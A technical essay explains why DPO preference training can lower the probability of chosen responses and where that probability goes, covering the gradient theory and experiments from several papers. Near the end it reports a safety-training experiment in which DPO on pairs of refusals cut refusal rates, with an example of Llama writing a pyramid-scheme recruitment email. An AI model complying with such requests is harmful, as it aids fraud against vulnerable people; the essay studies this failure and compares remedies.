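Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen response can lose probability even when both responses are single tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a statement was something they would say, then used DPO on one prompt at a time to make the model prefer one single-token answer to another, such as "Yes" to "No". The probability of the chosen token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point during training in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Earlier work had attributed such drops to limited model capacity, multiple examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since the drops occurred with one example and one token, and also in models that had skipped SFT.

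The explanation of Razin and colleagues starts from how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding (Yuan and colleagues' hidden state). Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. Razin and colleagues treat both $h$ and the unembeddings as directly trainable, which is a simplification, because a real model can change $h$ only through the layers that compute it. For one pair of single-token responses, the chosen log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

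$$(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \big\langle W_w - \bar{W},\; W_w - W_l \big\rangle$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

The first part comes from training the unembeddings, has the same form as the result for independent scores, and is never negative. The second part comes from training the hidden embedding, which moves in the direction $W_w - W_l$, from the rejected token's vector towards the chosen one's. This raises the score of any token whose vector lies in that direction. If other tokens' vectors lie further along it than the chosen token's does, their scores rise more, and the chosen token can lose probability.

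A model with three tokens and one-dimensional vectors shows how the chosen and rejected probabilities can fall together. The rejected token is at −3, the chosen token at −1 and a third token at +2. The hidden embedding $h$ starts at 0, so each token has a probability of one third. DPO moves $h$ in the direction −1 − (−3) = +2. In units of the step size, the scores change by −6 for the rejected token, −2 for the chosen one and +4 for the third. After normalisation, the log-probabilities change by −4.67, −0.67 and +5.33. The chosen token is now more likely than the rejected one, as intended, but both have lost probability to the third token.

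Razin and colleagues describe the general result in terms of similarity. The chosen token's probability falls faster when the inner product $\langle W_w, W_l\rangle$ is larger and when the other probable tokens align more with $W_w - W_l$. But if the two tokens had identical vectors, the hidden embedding would not move at all. The inner product lowers the chosen token's probability most when the rejected token's vector points in the same direction as the chosen token's and is longer.

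The formula also resolves the apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues. Their single-token proof holds the hidden state fixed, which removes the second part of the formula and leaves only the part that can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never becomes less likely when the hidden embedding is fixed, even if the probabilities start out uneven. The general formulas also agree. In the three-token example, the gradients with respect to $h$ are −1/3 for the chosen token and −7/3 for the rejected one. The chosen gradient's squared length is 1/9 and the inner product of the two gradients is 7/9, so Yuan and colleagues' formula gives the same change, 1/9 − 7/9 = −0.67. The embedding theory is a special case of gradient entanglement and shows where the inner product comes from.

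The single-token drops are less dramatic than they appear, because Razin and colleagues report the largest fall between any two training steps rather than the change from start to finish. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" was on average 0.87 above its starting value after 5 steps, 0.42 above it after 25 and 0.18 above it after 100. In Gemma-2B, the chosen token was more than 0.7 above its starting value after 100 steps for both reported pairs. These runs do not meet the paper's definition of likelihood displacement, which compares the end of training with the beginning. The clearest exception was OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", where "No" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after 100 steps in only one of eight runs.

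The formula may explain the early rise and later fall. As the hidden embedding moves in one direction, tokens that lie further in that direction than the chosen token gain probability and count for more in the average $\bar{W}$. Once the average also lies further in that direction than the chosen token, the second part of the formula turns negative.

### From single tokens to whole responses

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at different positions also interact. In the theorem of Razin and colleagues for this case, the inner product of the two gradients includes a sum over every pair of positions, one from each response:

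$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h^w_k, h^l_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is its equivalent for the rejected response. The coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ lies between −2 and 2 and measures how similar the corrections to the token scores are at the two positions. Positive terms lower the probability of the chosen response. A similar sum over pairs of positions within the chosen response has the opposite sign, so its positive terms raise that probability.

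More than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average across three models and two datasets, so Razin and colleagues replace all of them with 1. They also drop the terms that depend on unembeddings. What remains is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in the chosen response's probability, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Because of the simplifications, a score above zero doesn't guarantee a fall. Razin and colleagues use CHES to rank pairs by how much displacement they are likely to cause, and on real datasets it ranked them better than counting the edits between the responses did.

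CHES is sensitive to the lengths of the two responses. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a ten-token chosen response and a twenty-token rejected one would score 200 − 100 = 100. With the labels swapped, the score would be 200 − 400 = −200. Something similar happens in practice. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, and the pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues also define a version that uses averages instead of sums, which gives zero in both of these examples.

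*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that several papers attribute displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses but measure that similarity in different ways. The choice of measure matters because two texts can share most of their words and still have different hidden embeddings, which also depend on the model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theoretical understanding of displacement as partial.

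Most of these formulas cover training on only a single pair. Razin and colleagues extend theirs to many pairs with single-token responses, and find two ways in which one pair can lower the probability of another's chosen response. First, one prompt's chosen token may be another's rejected token. Second, even unrelated pairs can interfere. Suppose one pair favours "Paris" over "London", and the chosen answer to another prompt is "Yes". If "Paris" is more probable than "London" on that second prompt, training on the first pair tends to lower the probability of "Yes" there.

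The sentiment experiment had built-in contradictions, because the label "positive" was correct for some tweets and wrong for others. This might help explain why the chosen responses with suffixes became less likely when the one-pair formula predicted the opposite. It can't be the whole explanation, since the single-token labels had the same contradictions and still became more likely.

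## What happens to chosen and rejected probabilities in practice

Whether a chosen response gains or loses probability depends on gradients that differ between models and between pairs, so researchers have to measure it. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as training that lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The definition also applies to a single pair. They call the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct.

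Many papers plot the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. It starts at zero, so displacement means the chosen response's implicit reward ends below zero. If it rises to 10 and then falls to 2, the response is still more probable than before training. Some papers also call this later fall displacement, so it helps to check a curve's final value as well as its slope.

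### The first reports

In early 2024, several groups described a fall in the probability of chosen responses. According to a summary by Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues saw it on datasets whose paired responses differ by only a few edits. Pal's group proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive to prevent it.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, each with a chosen and a rejected summary. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

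Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that preference training can either lower or raise the probability of chosen responses. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of its own responses to AlpacaFarm prompts, both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable throughout training. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less so. In both settings, SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

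Tajwar and colleagues think the contrast arose because UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the responses differ more in meaning. This is plausible, but the two runs also used models of different sizes with different SFT data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In both settings, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model more than SFT on the chosen responses did, so the Pythia model's output improved even though its chosen responses became less probable.

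In February 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* cited eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses towards zero. The pattern is clearly common, but the number of papers doesn't show how common, because researchers have less reason to write about runs where it doesn't occur.

### Nine losses on the same summaries

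Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR with DPO and eight other losses that use the same kind of pairs:

| Loss | Main difference from DPO | Chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Falls |
| R-DPO | Corrects the margin for length | Falls |
| SimPO | Averages over tokens and has no reference model | Falls (average per token) |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed margin | Falls (average per token) |
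| SPPO | Has a separate target for each response | Rises |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Add an SFT term for the chosen response | Rises |
| DPO-Positive | Adds a penalty if the chosen response falls below its reference value | Rises |

Wherever the chosen summary fell, the rejected one fell further. Under SPPO the rejected summary fell while the chosen one rose.

The losses that raised the chosen summary's probability all give more weight to the positive term than to the negative term, at least when the chosen summary needs it. DPO weights the two equally. In the earlier example, the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.2, so equal weights change the chosen log-probability by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If the positive term has 1.5 times the weight of the negative one, the chosen log-probability changes by 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3, and the rejected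 one still falls, by 2.2. If the ratio is 4, both rise. For KTO, another loss that Yuan and colleagues analyse, developers tune the two weights themselves, so we can't make a general prediction from the formula.

The model and the data stayed the same, so the different directions must come from the losses. Preference pairs don't by themselves force the chosen response's probability down. However, these curves can't show which model writes the best summaries.

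### Similar and dissimilar pairs

Razin and colleagues instead kept the loss the same and changed the data. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback with CHES, their measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. They then took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring pairs, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest-scoring pairs. For each subset, they trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

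Exactly as the theory predicted, the chosen responses did worse in subsets with higher scores. They lost a lot of probability on the most similar pairs and gained some on the least similar pairs. This was true of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with results averaged over three runs, and the findings were similar on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss.

Razin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a cause of displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more probable in almost all of these subsets, and the few decreases were minor. Displacement was therefore not the normal outcome of these short runs, and it was most severe when they selected pairs with high CHES scores.

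CHES is sensitive to length, and the least similar pairs often had a longer chosen response, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of length. Some of the effect may come from a long rejected response having a larger gradient than a short chosen one.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, with refusals labelled as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO made the chosen responses less probable, and the models began to refuse less often. When the pairs instead came from a diverse set of other models and were labelled by people, the chosen responses became more probable. The responses within these pairs were more distinct, but they were also off-policy, so their source may have contributed to the increase.

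### More pairs and more steps

Training on many preference pairs can lower the probability of chosen responses that training on one pair would raise. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely, as did a response similar in meaning to it, and the rejected response became less likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

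Tajwar and colleagues saw the same thing when they used IPO on a simplified problem with artificial responses. With few prompts, training raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. As they added prompts while keeping the model the same size, the probability of the chosen responses began to fall too.

The chosen log-probability can also change direction during a run. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and found that the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. They also tracked the squared length of the chosen gradient minus its inner product with the rejected gradient, whose sign determines whether a small step raises or lowers the chosen log-probability. This difference was positive at first and later turned negative, in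 line with the theory.

In another test, they asked the same model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five of its correct responses to five incorrect ones. The probabilities of the chosen responses rose and those of the rejected ones fell. The dataset had only one prompt, so other prompts couldn't interfere.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar rise and fall. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 preference pairs. For some prompts, GPT-4o wrote the chosen description with full access to the image, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one under worse conditions. Sometimes the model continued the opening of the chosen description without seeing the image, so the two responses shared many tokens.

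Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, dropped after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the rejected responses ended near −25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen responses gained about 20 in log-probability and the rejected ones lost about 250, more than ten times as much. Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but it does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition, because the chosen responses ended more probable than they began.

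Training went through the data only once, so each pair contributed to only one of thousands of updates. Almost all the movement in a typical pair's probabilities must therefore have come from training on other pairs. This may be one reason the single-pair formulas are imperfect at predicting which way probabilities move in large runs.

### The argument that some decline is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that chosen responses should lose probability when DPO follows SFT. Their argument starts from an identity:

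$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The left side is the average change in log-probability over responses that the reference model would write. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so any change to the model makes this average negative.

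Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first response becomes more likely, but the average change in log probability, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.5 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.09. The average is negative because probabilities must sum to one, and a loss in probability lowers the logarithm more than an equal gain raises it.

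Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that this alone doesn't show that chosen responses must become less likely. But developers often run SFT on the chosen responses first. If the reference model's output then matches the distribution of chosen responses exactly, the average over the chosen responses is the average in the identity, so it must fall and probability must move to responses outside the data. The Pythia runs fit this account, since the average for the chosen summaries declined after SFT and stayed above zero without it.

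The mathematics is right, but real models meet its condition only roughly. Tajwar and colleagues object that in typical pipelines the reference model writes both responses, so its distribution can't match that of the chosen ones alone. They add that even SFT on the chosen responses may not reproduce their distribution. The TL;DR experiments of Yuan and colleagues support this objection. In some of their runs, both the chosen and rejected summaries became more probable on an evaluation set, which could not happen on average if the reference model matched the chosen summaries. The identity also applies only to new responses, because a model can memorise the responses in its training set and make them more probable.

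Chosen probabilities can also fall without SFT on the chosen responses. In the GPT-2 Medium run in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, the average chosen log-probability fell by 61, even though the released GPT-2 checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference model. The argument also can't explain why training the same starting model raises the probability of the chosen responses in one subset of UltraFeedback and lowers it in another.

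The identity also doesn't limit the size of the decline. The average decline equals the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, while the penalty in the RLHF objective uses the divergence in the other direction. That penalty is large when the trained model writes things the reference model would not. A model can therefore keep the penalty small even as it stops writing things the reference model would write, which increases the divergence in the identity.

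In on-policy data, the reference model wrote both responses, so a response picked at random from a pair is an ordinary sample from that model. The identity then implies that, over new pairs, the average changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities must add up to less than zero. If the chosen responses gain 5 on average, the rejected ones must lose more than 5. This applies to any training method, so a fall that exceeds the rise on such pairs is not evidence that DPO in particular teaches avoidance.

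In practice, the responses may not be new, exact samples from the reference model. The SFT run on AlpacaFarm raised the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, which is impossible on average with such samples. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours text that is already likely, would be enough to make the samples inexact.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* gives a different reason to expect a decline. The DPO loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, instead of all possible responses. Any optimal solution to that objective gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is likely when the data has only two responses per prompt. But the DPO loss also follows from the original objective, whose solution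 can raise the chosen response's probability. The result therefore shows that the loss permits displacement, not that training will produce it. The guaranteed fall in log-probability is also only 1, far less than the fall of 61 in GPT-2 Medium.

### When chosen responses rise, fall or hold steady

Rejected responses lost probability in every ordinary DPO run above for which researchers reported the change. Chosen responses gained probability in some runs and lost it in others, and the evidence about what determines the direction is stronger for some conditions than for others.

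The effect of the loss is clearest, because Yuan and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and data fixed. Giving the positive term more weight makes the probability of chosen responses more likely to rise, and adding an SFT term can also keep it steady. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a flat chosen reward under a length-normalised form of DPO with an SFT term, but does not test whether the reward would have fallen without that term. Chosen probabilities can also stay steady because training barely changes the probability of either response, as happened when Huang and colleagues used IPO on InternVL3.

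With ordinary DPO, whether the probability of chosen responses rises or falls depends mostly on the data. The CHES experiment is good evidence that it tends to rise when the chosen and rejected responses have very different representations and fall when they are similar, although response length may explain part of this. A developer can compute CHES scores before training with one pass over the dataset. The number of pairs also matters, at least in small experiments. A measurement early in training may show a rise that later shrinks or disappears.

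The effect of SFT is less certain. The direct comparison used one Pythia model and one dataset, and probabilities also fall without SFT. The effect of model size is even harder to judge, because Tajwar and colleagues' larger model also had more distinct pairs.

The available experiment on higher-quality chosen responses did not measure whether their probability rises more, though that would be natural to expect. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback after replacing the chosen responses with the best of several that the model had written itself, as ranked by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs, and 58.6% after a second round with fresh responses. They report no log-probabilities for these models, so the better chosen responses may have improved the output without becoming more probable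 themselves.

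## Where the removed probability goes

When DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, other responses must become more likely. Whether the training does harm depends on what those responses are. When safety training makes a refusal less likely, users won't notice if the probability moves to a differently worded refusal, but the model becomes less safe if it moves to an answer that complies with the request.

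### A push down that raises only the favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that lowering the probability of an unlikely output can shift probability almost entirely to the output that was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, so it occurs even in a simple classifier.

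Suppose a model has four possible outputs and training pushes down the least likely one, D. If training changes only the last layer, a step of size one has these effects:

| Output | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

D's score falls by one minus its probability, and every other output's score rises by that output's probability. After normalisation, only A's probability is higher, by 0.11. Only 0.04 of that came from D. The rest came from B and C, which nobody had labelled as bad.

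Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuition for this. Training can make D less likely by lowering its score or by raising the other scores, which shrinks D's share of the total. Raising the score of the most likely output increases the total fastest, so the gradient raises that score the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same pattern for reinforcement learning, where a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

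An output gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average score does, weighting each output by its probability. For a small push on D, this means that output $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_D$$

In the example, the threshold on the right side is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only A's probability is above it. The sum of squares is larger when a few outputs hold most of the probability, so squeezing is stronger when the model is more confident. A less likely D also raises the threshold, because less is subtracted. If all four outputs were equally likely, the threshold would be zero, and A, B and C would share the gain equally.

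Pushing down the most likely output, by contrast, doesn't make any other output less likely. Its probability is never smaller than the sum of the squared probabilities, so the threshold is zero or below. If A were the rejected output, the same step would change the four probabilities to 0.45, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.06. Ren and Sutherland use this contrast to help explain why on-policy data often works better, since a model's own responses consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability.

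They demonstrated the contrast with a classifier that had 50 possible outputs, seven of them fairly likely. When they lowered the probability of the most likely output, three other likely outputs gained probability and the rest barely changed. When they lowered the probability of an output that started at about one in 100,000, the most likely output gained a lot and all the others fell, including those three. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs, and a language model's vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens.

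### Why the chosen response does not always cancel the effect

The example with four outputs has no chosen response. If C is chosen and is pushed up as much as D is pushed down, the changes to A's and B's scores cancel, leaving +1 for C and −1 for D. The probabilities become 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02, so the favourite loses probability and there is no squeezing. This agrees with the earlier result that a chosen token can't lose probability when training on a single pair changes only the last layer.

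But the two pushes can cancel only when they act on the same prediction. The chosen and rejected responses share a context only until they first differ. After that, the model predicts each rejected token from text that the chosen response doesn't contain, and nothing pushes up an alternative in that exact context.

Ren tested whether squeezing can build up in this way, using a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, and the chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Training that also pushed down the rejected sequences made the predictions more concentrated, even though the pushes up and down were equally strong. Ren's explanation is that pushes up spread probability over many different continuations, while pushes down keep moving it to whichever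 continuation is already most likely.

*SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole sequences. This step requires more than normalisation, because an update that lowered one sequence's probability and simply rescaled the others would raise them all in the same proportion. For the most likely sequence to gain while the others lose, the update must also change their relative probabilities. In a language model, that change depends on how the model shares parameters between contexts.

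### What the probing experiment found

To see where the removed probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of texts other than the prompt's own two responses. Some were ChatGPT rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, which either kept the meaning and changed the words or kept the format and changed the meaning. Others were responses to different prompts, unrelated English sentences and jumbled words.

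The probability of the rejected responses fell faster than that of their rephrasings, while the probability of the chosen responses fell more slowly than that of theirs. The rephrasings of the rejected responses also lost probability faster than those of the chosen ones, so DPO taught the models a preference that extended somewhat beyond the exact wording of the pairs, though only for prompts they had trained on. Still, the models became less likely to write even the rephrasings of the chosen responses.

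None of the tracked texts gained probability over the DPO run that Ren and Sutherland describe in most detail. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. If the responses had 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had earlier raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

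This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as expected from the squeezing effect, but weaker evidence about which responses the model would now write. Each top token is the model's most likely next token given the chosen response up to that point, so the top tokens together aren't a text the model generated. The top token at a position can also change during training, so the rise doesn't prove that the originally most likely tokens gained probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such concentration may explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

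They also varied how long the models trained on the chosen responses before DPO. The probabilities of nearly all the tracked texts fell faster during DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one. This fits the theory, since long SFT makes a model more confident and can make the rejected responses even less likely. It also adds to the evidence from the earlier Pythia runs that SFT worsens displacement. However, a model has partly memorised the chosen responses after ten passes, which alone gives their log-probabilities more room to fall.

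### Teaching the rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by adding the rejected responses to the SFT data, so that the model learned to imitate both responses in each pair, and then running DPO as usual. Teaching a model responses it is about to unlearn is less counterproductive than it sounds, because many rejected responses are reasonable answers that a judge liked less.

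They tested the method on Qwen1.5-1.8B with HH-RLHF data. Two language models compared its responses with those of a model that had gone through the standard pipeline, on about 1,000 new prompts. The win rates for the model that had also imitated rejected responses were:

| Passes of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
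| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. As predicted, the tracked texts lost probability more slowly and the top tokens gained less. At the start of DPO, the top tokens even lost probability, because many of them now belonged to rejected responses.

The judges disagreed considerably about the size of the improvement, and after two passes Claude saw almost none. The modified SFT stage also used twice as many responses, so the model got more training. The extra SFT can't explain the result by itself, since the model was worse when SFT ended, but it may have prepared the model better for DPO in ways unrelated to squeezing. The comparison also left out responses that had degenerated into repetition, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with the new method.

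Standard DPO still improved the model despite the squeezing. After four passes, the model from the standard pipeline beat its SFT version in 67.3% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 64.1% with Claude.

Another approach is to push down less on rejected responses that are already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the gradient when a response's probability is extremely low. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do something similar for models that describe images. They multiply the rejected response's change in log-probability, $\Delta_l$, by a weight between zero and one that shrinks as the response's average log-probability per token falls. Once the weight is close to zero, making the rejected response even less likely barely lowers the loss, so training lowers it mainly by making the chosen response more likely.

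Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, captions from the model trained with their method scored 142.6 on a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for SFT. On MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, their method scored 89.6, while DPO scored 84.9, no better than the starting model. But they also changed the SFT stage and used mostly on-policy rejected responses, so these scores don't show how much the weight contributed. They attribute the gains mainly to the weight, based on ablations in which they removed parts of the method.

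### How the gain can go to an opposite answer

Squeezing favours responses that the model already considers likely, which may be perfectly good. In the embedding theory of Razin and colleagues, the gain can instead go to an answer that means the opposite of the chosen one. As explained earlier, training on a single pair of one-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, from the rejected token's vector towards the chosen one's. The log-probability of any other token $z$, with vector $W_z$, then changes at a rate proportional to

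$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all the other tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose vectors point furthest in that direction. Nothing in this expression favours a token for already being likely.

Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that these answers have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and −1. This is plausible, since "Never" is a stronger form of "No" and "Yes" is its opposite. The hidden embedding starts at zero. Fixed biases added to the scores give "No" a probability of 0.85, "Never" 0.10 and "Yes" 0.05.

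Now DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction from the rejected token to the chosen one is 1 − 2 = −1, so the hidden embedding moves towards the negative end of the axis, where "Yes" is:

| Answer | Position | Before | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

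The loss falls throughout because "No" becomes steadily more likely relative to "Never". After one unit, the probability of "Yes" is almost six times what it was at the start, and after two units "Yes" is the most likely answer. Training on the pair moves the model away from "Never", which here also means toward "Yes".

Here the most likely answer loses probability and the least likely of the three gains the most, which is the reverse of squeezing. The results differ because the squeezing example changes only the last layer, while this one changes only the hidden embedding. Real training changes both, so neither example is enough to predict which response will gain probability.

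### Opposite answers in the single-token experiments

The same thing happened in real models, at least for a while. Razin and colleagues used DPO on one prompt at a time and recorded which tokens had gained the most probability after 5, 25 and 100 steps. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most after five steps in all eight runs, with an average gain of 0.40. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained the most early on included "Maybe", "No" and "Never", though each appeared in only one of five runs.

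Measurements of the models' vectors support the explanation. The direction $W_w - W_l$ has a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it, and the part at right angles was longer in every pair checked. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the vector for "No" had length 0.16 and the part at right angles had length 3.14. Training on that pair therefore moved the hidden embedding in a direction nearly at right angles to the vector for "No".

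However, the opposite answers did not keep their gains. In OLMo-1B, the token that had gained the most probability after 25 steps, 0.90 on average, was " no" with a space in front, which the model treats as a different token from "No". By step 100, " no" and " No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44. The chosen token had still lost its probability, but mostly to other ways of writing the same word. After 100 steps, no opposite answer was among the three biggest gainers in any DPO run, including those that started from models without SFT.

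This makes the result less alarming as a description of where training ends up. But real training usually goes through the data only a few times, so each pair directly contributes to only a few updates. The early steps, when the probability of "Yes" surged, may therefore be more relevant than the hundredth.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. They used pairs of the models' own responses. Another model judged which responses were refusals, and a reward model broke ties, which were common because both responses in most pairs were refusals.

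After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on new prompts were similar. In one example, Llama gave two almost identical refusals when asked to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. After being trained to prefer one refusal to the other, it wrote the email.

How the winner was chosen between two refusals doesn't seem to explain this, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of responses that complied. Refusals became rarer in both cases, even though every chosen response in the first group was a refusal. The drop in the second group is unsurprising, because that training favours a harmful answer.

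The size of the drop may depend on the settings. For these runs, Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, 50 times the rate in their single-token experiments. They also trained on only about 370 prompts, all of them unsafe requests. A developer who mixed such pairs into a large and varied dataset might see a smaller drop.

### Comparing the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop. The first was to add an SFT term to the loss. The second was to replace the models' own responses with the human-labelled pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one compliant response. The third was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs whose hidden embeddings were least similar, as measured by the length-adjusted CHES score. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to score lower than pairs in which both responses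 refused or both complied, so the filter was more likely to keep them.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the SFT term |

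All three remedies prevented the harm, but with filtering the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability. Filtering also raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, although the SFT term made the chosen responses more likely. The change in the chosen response's probability was therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave. Models trained on the filtered pairs refused more often than before, so the chosen refusals must have lost probability largely to other refusals.

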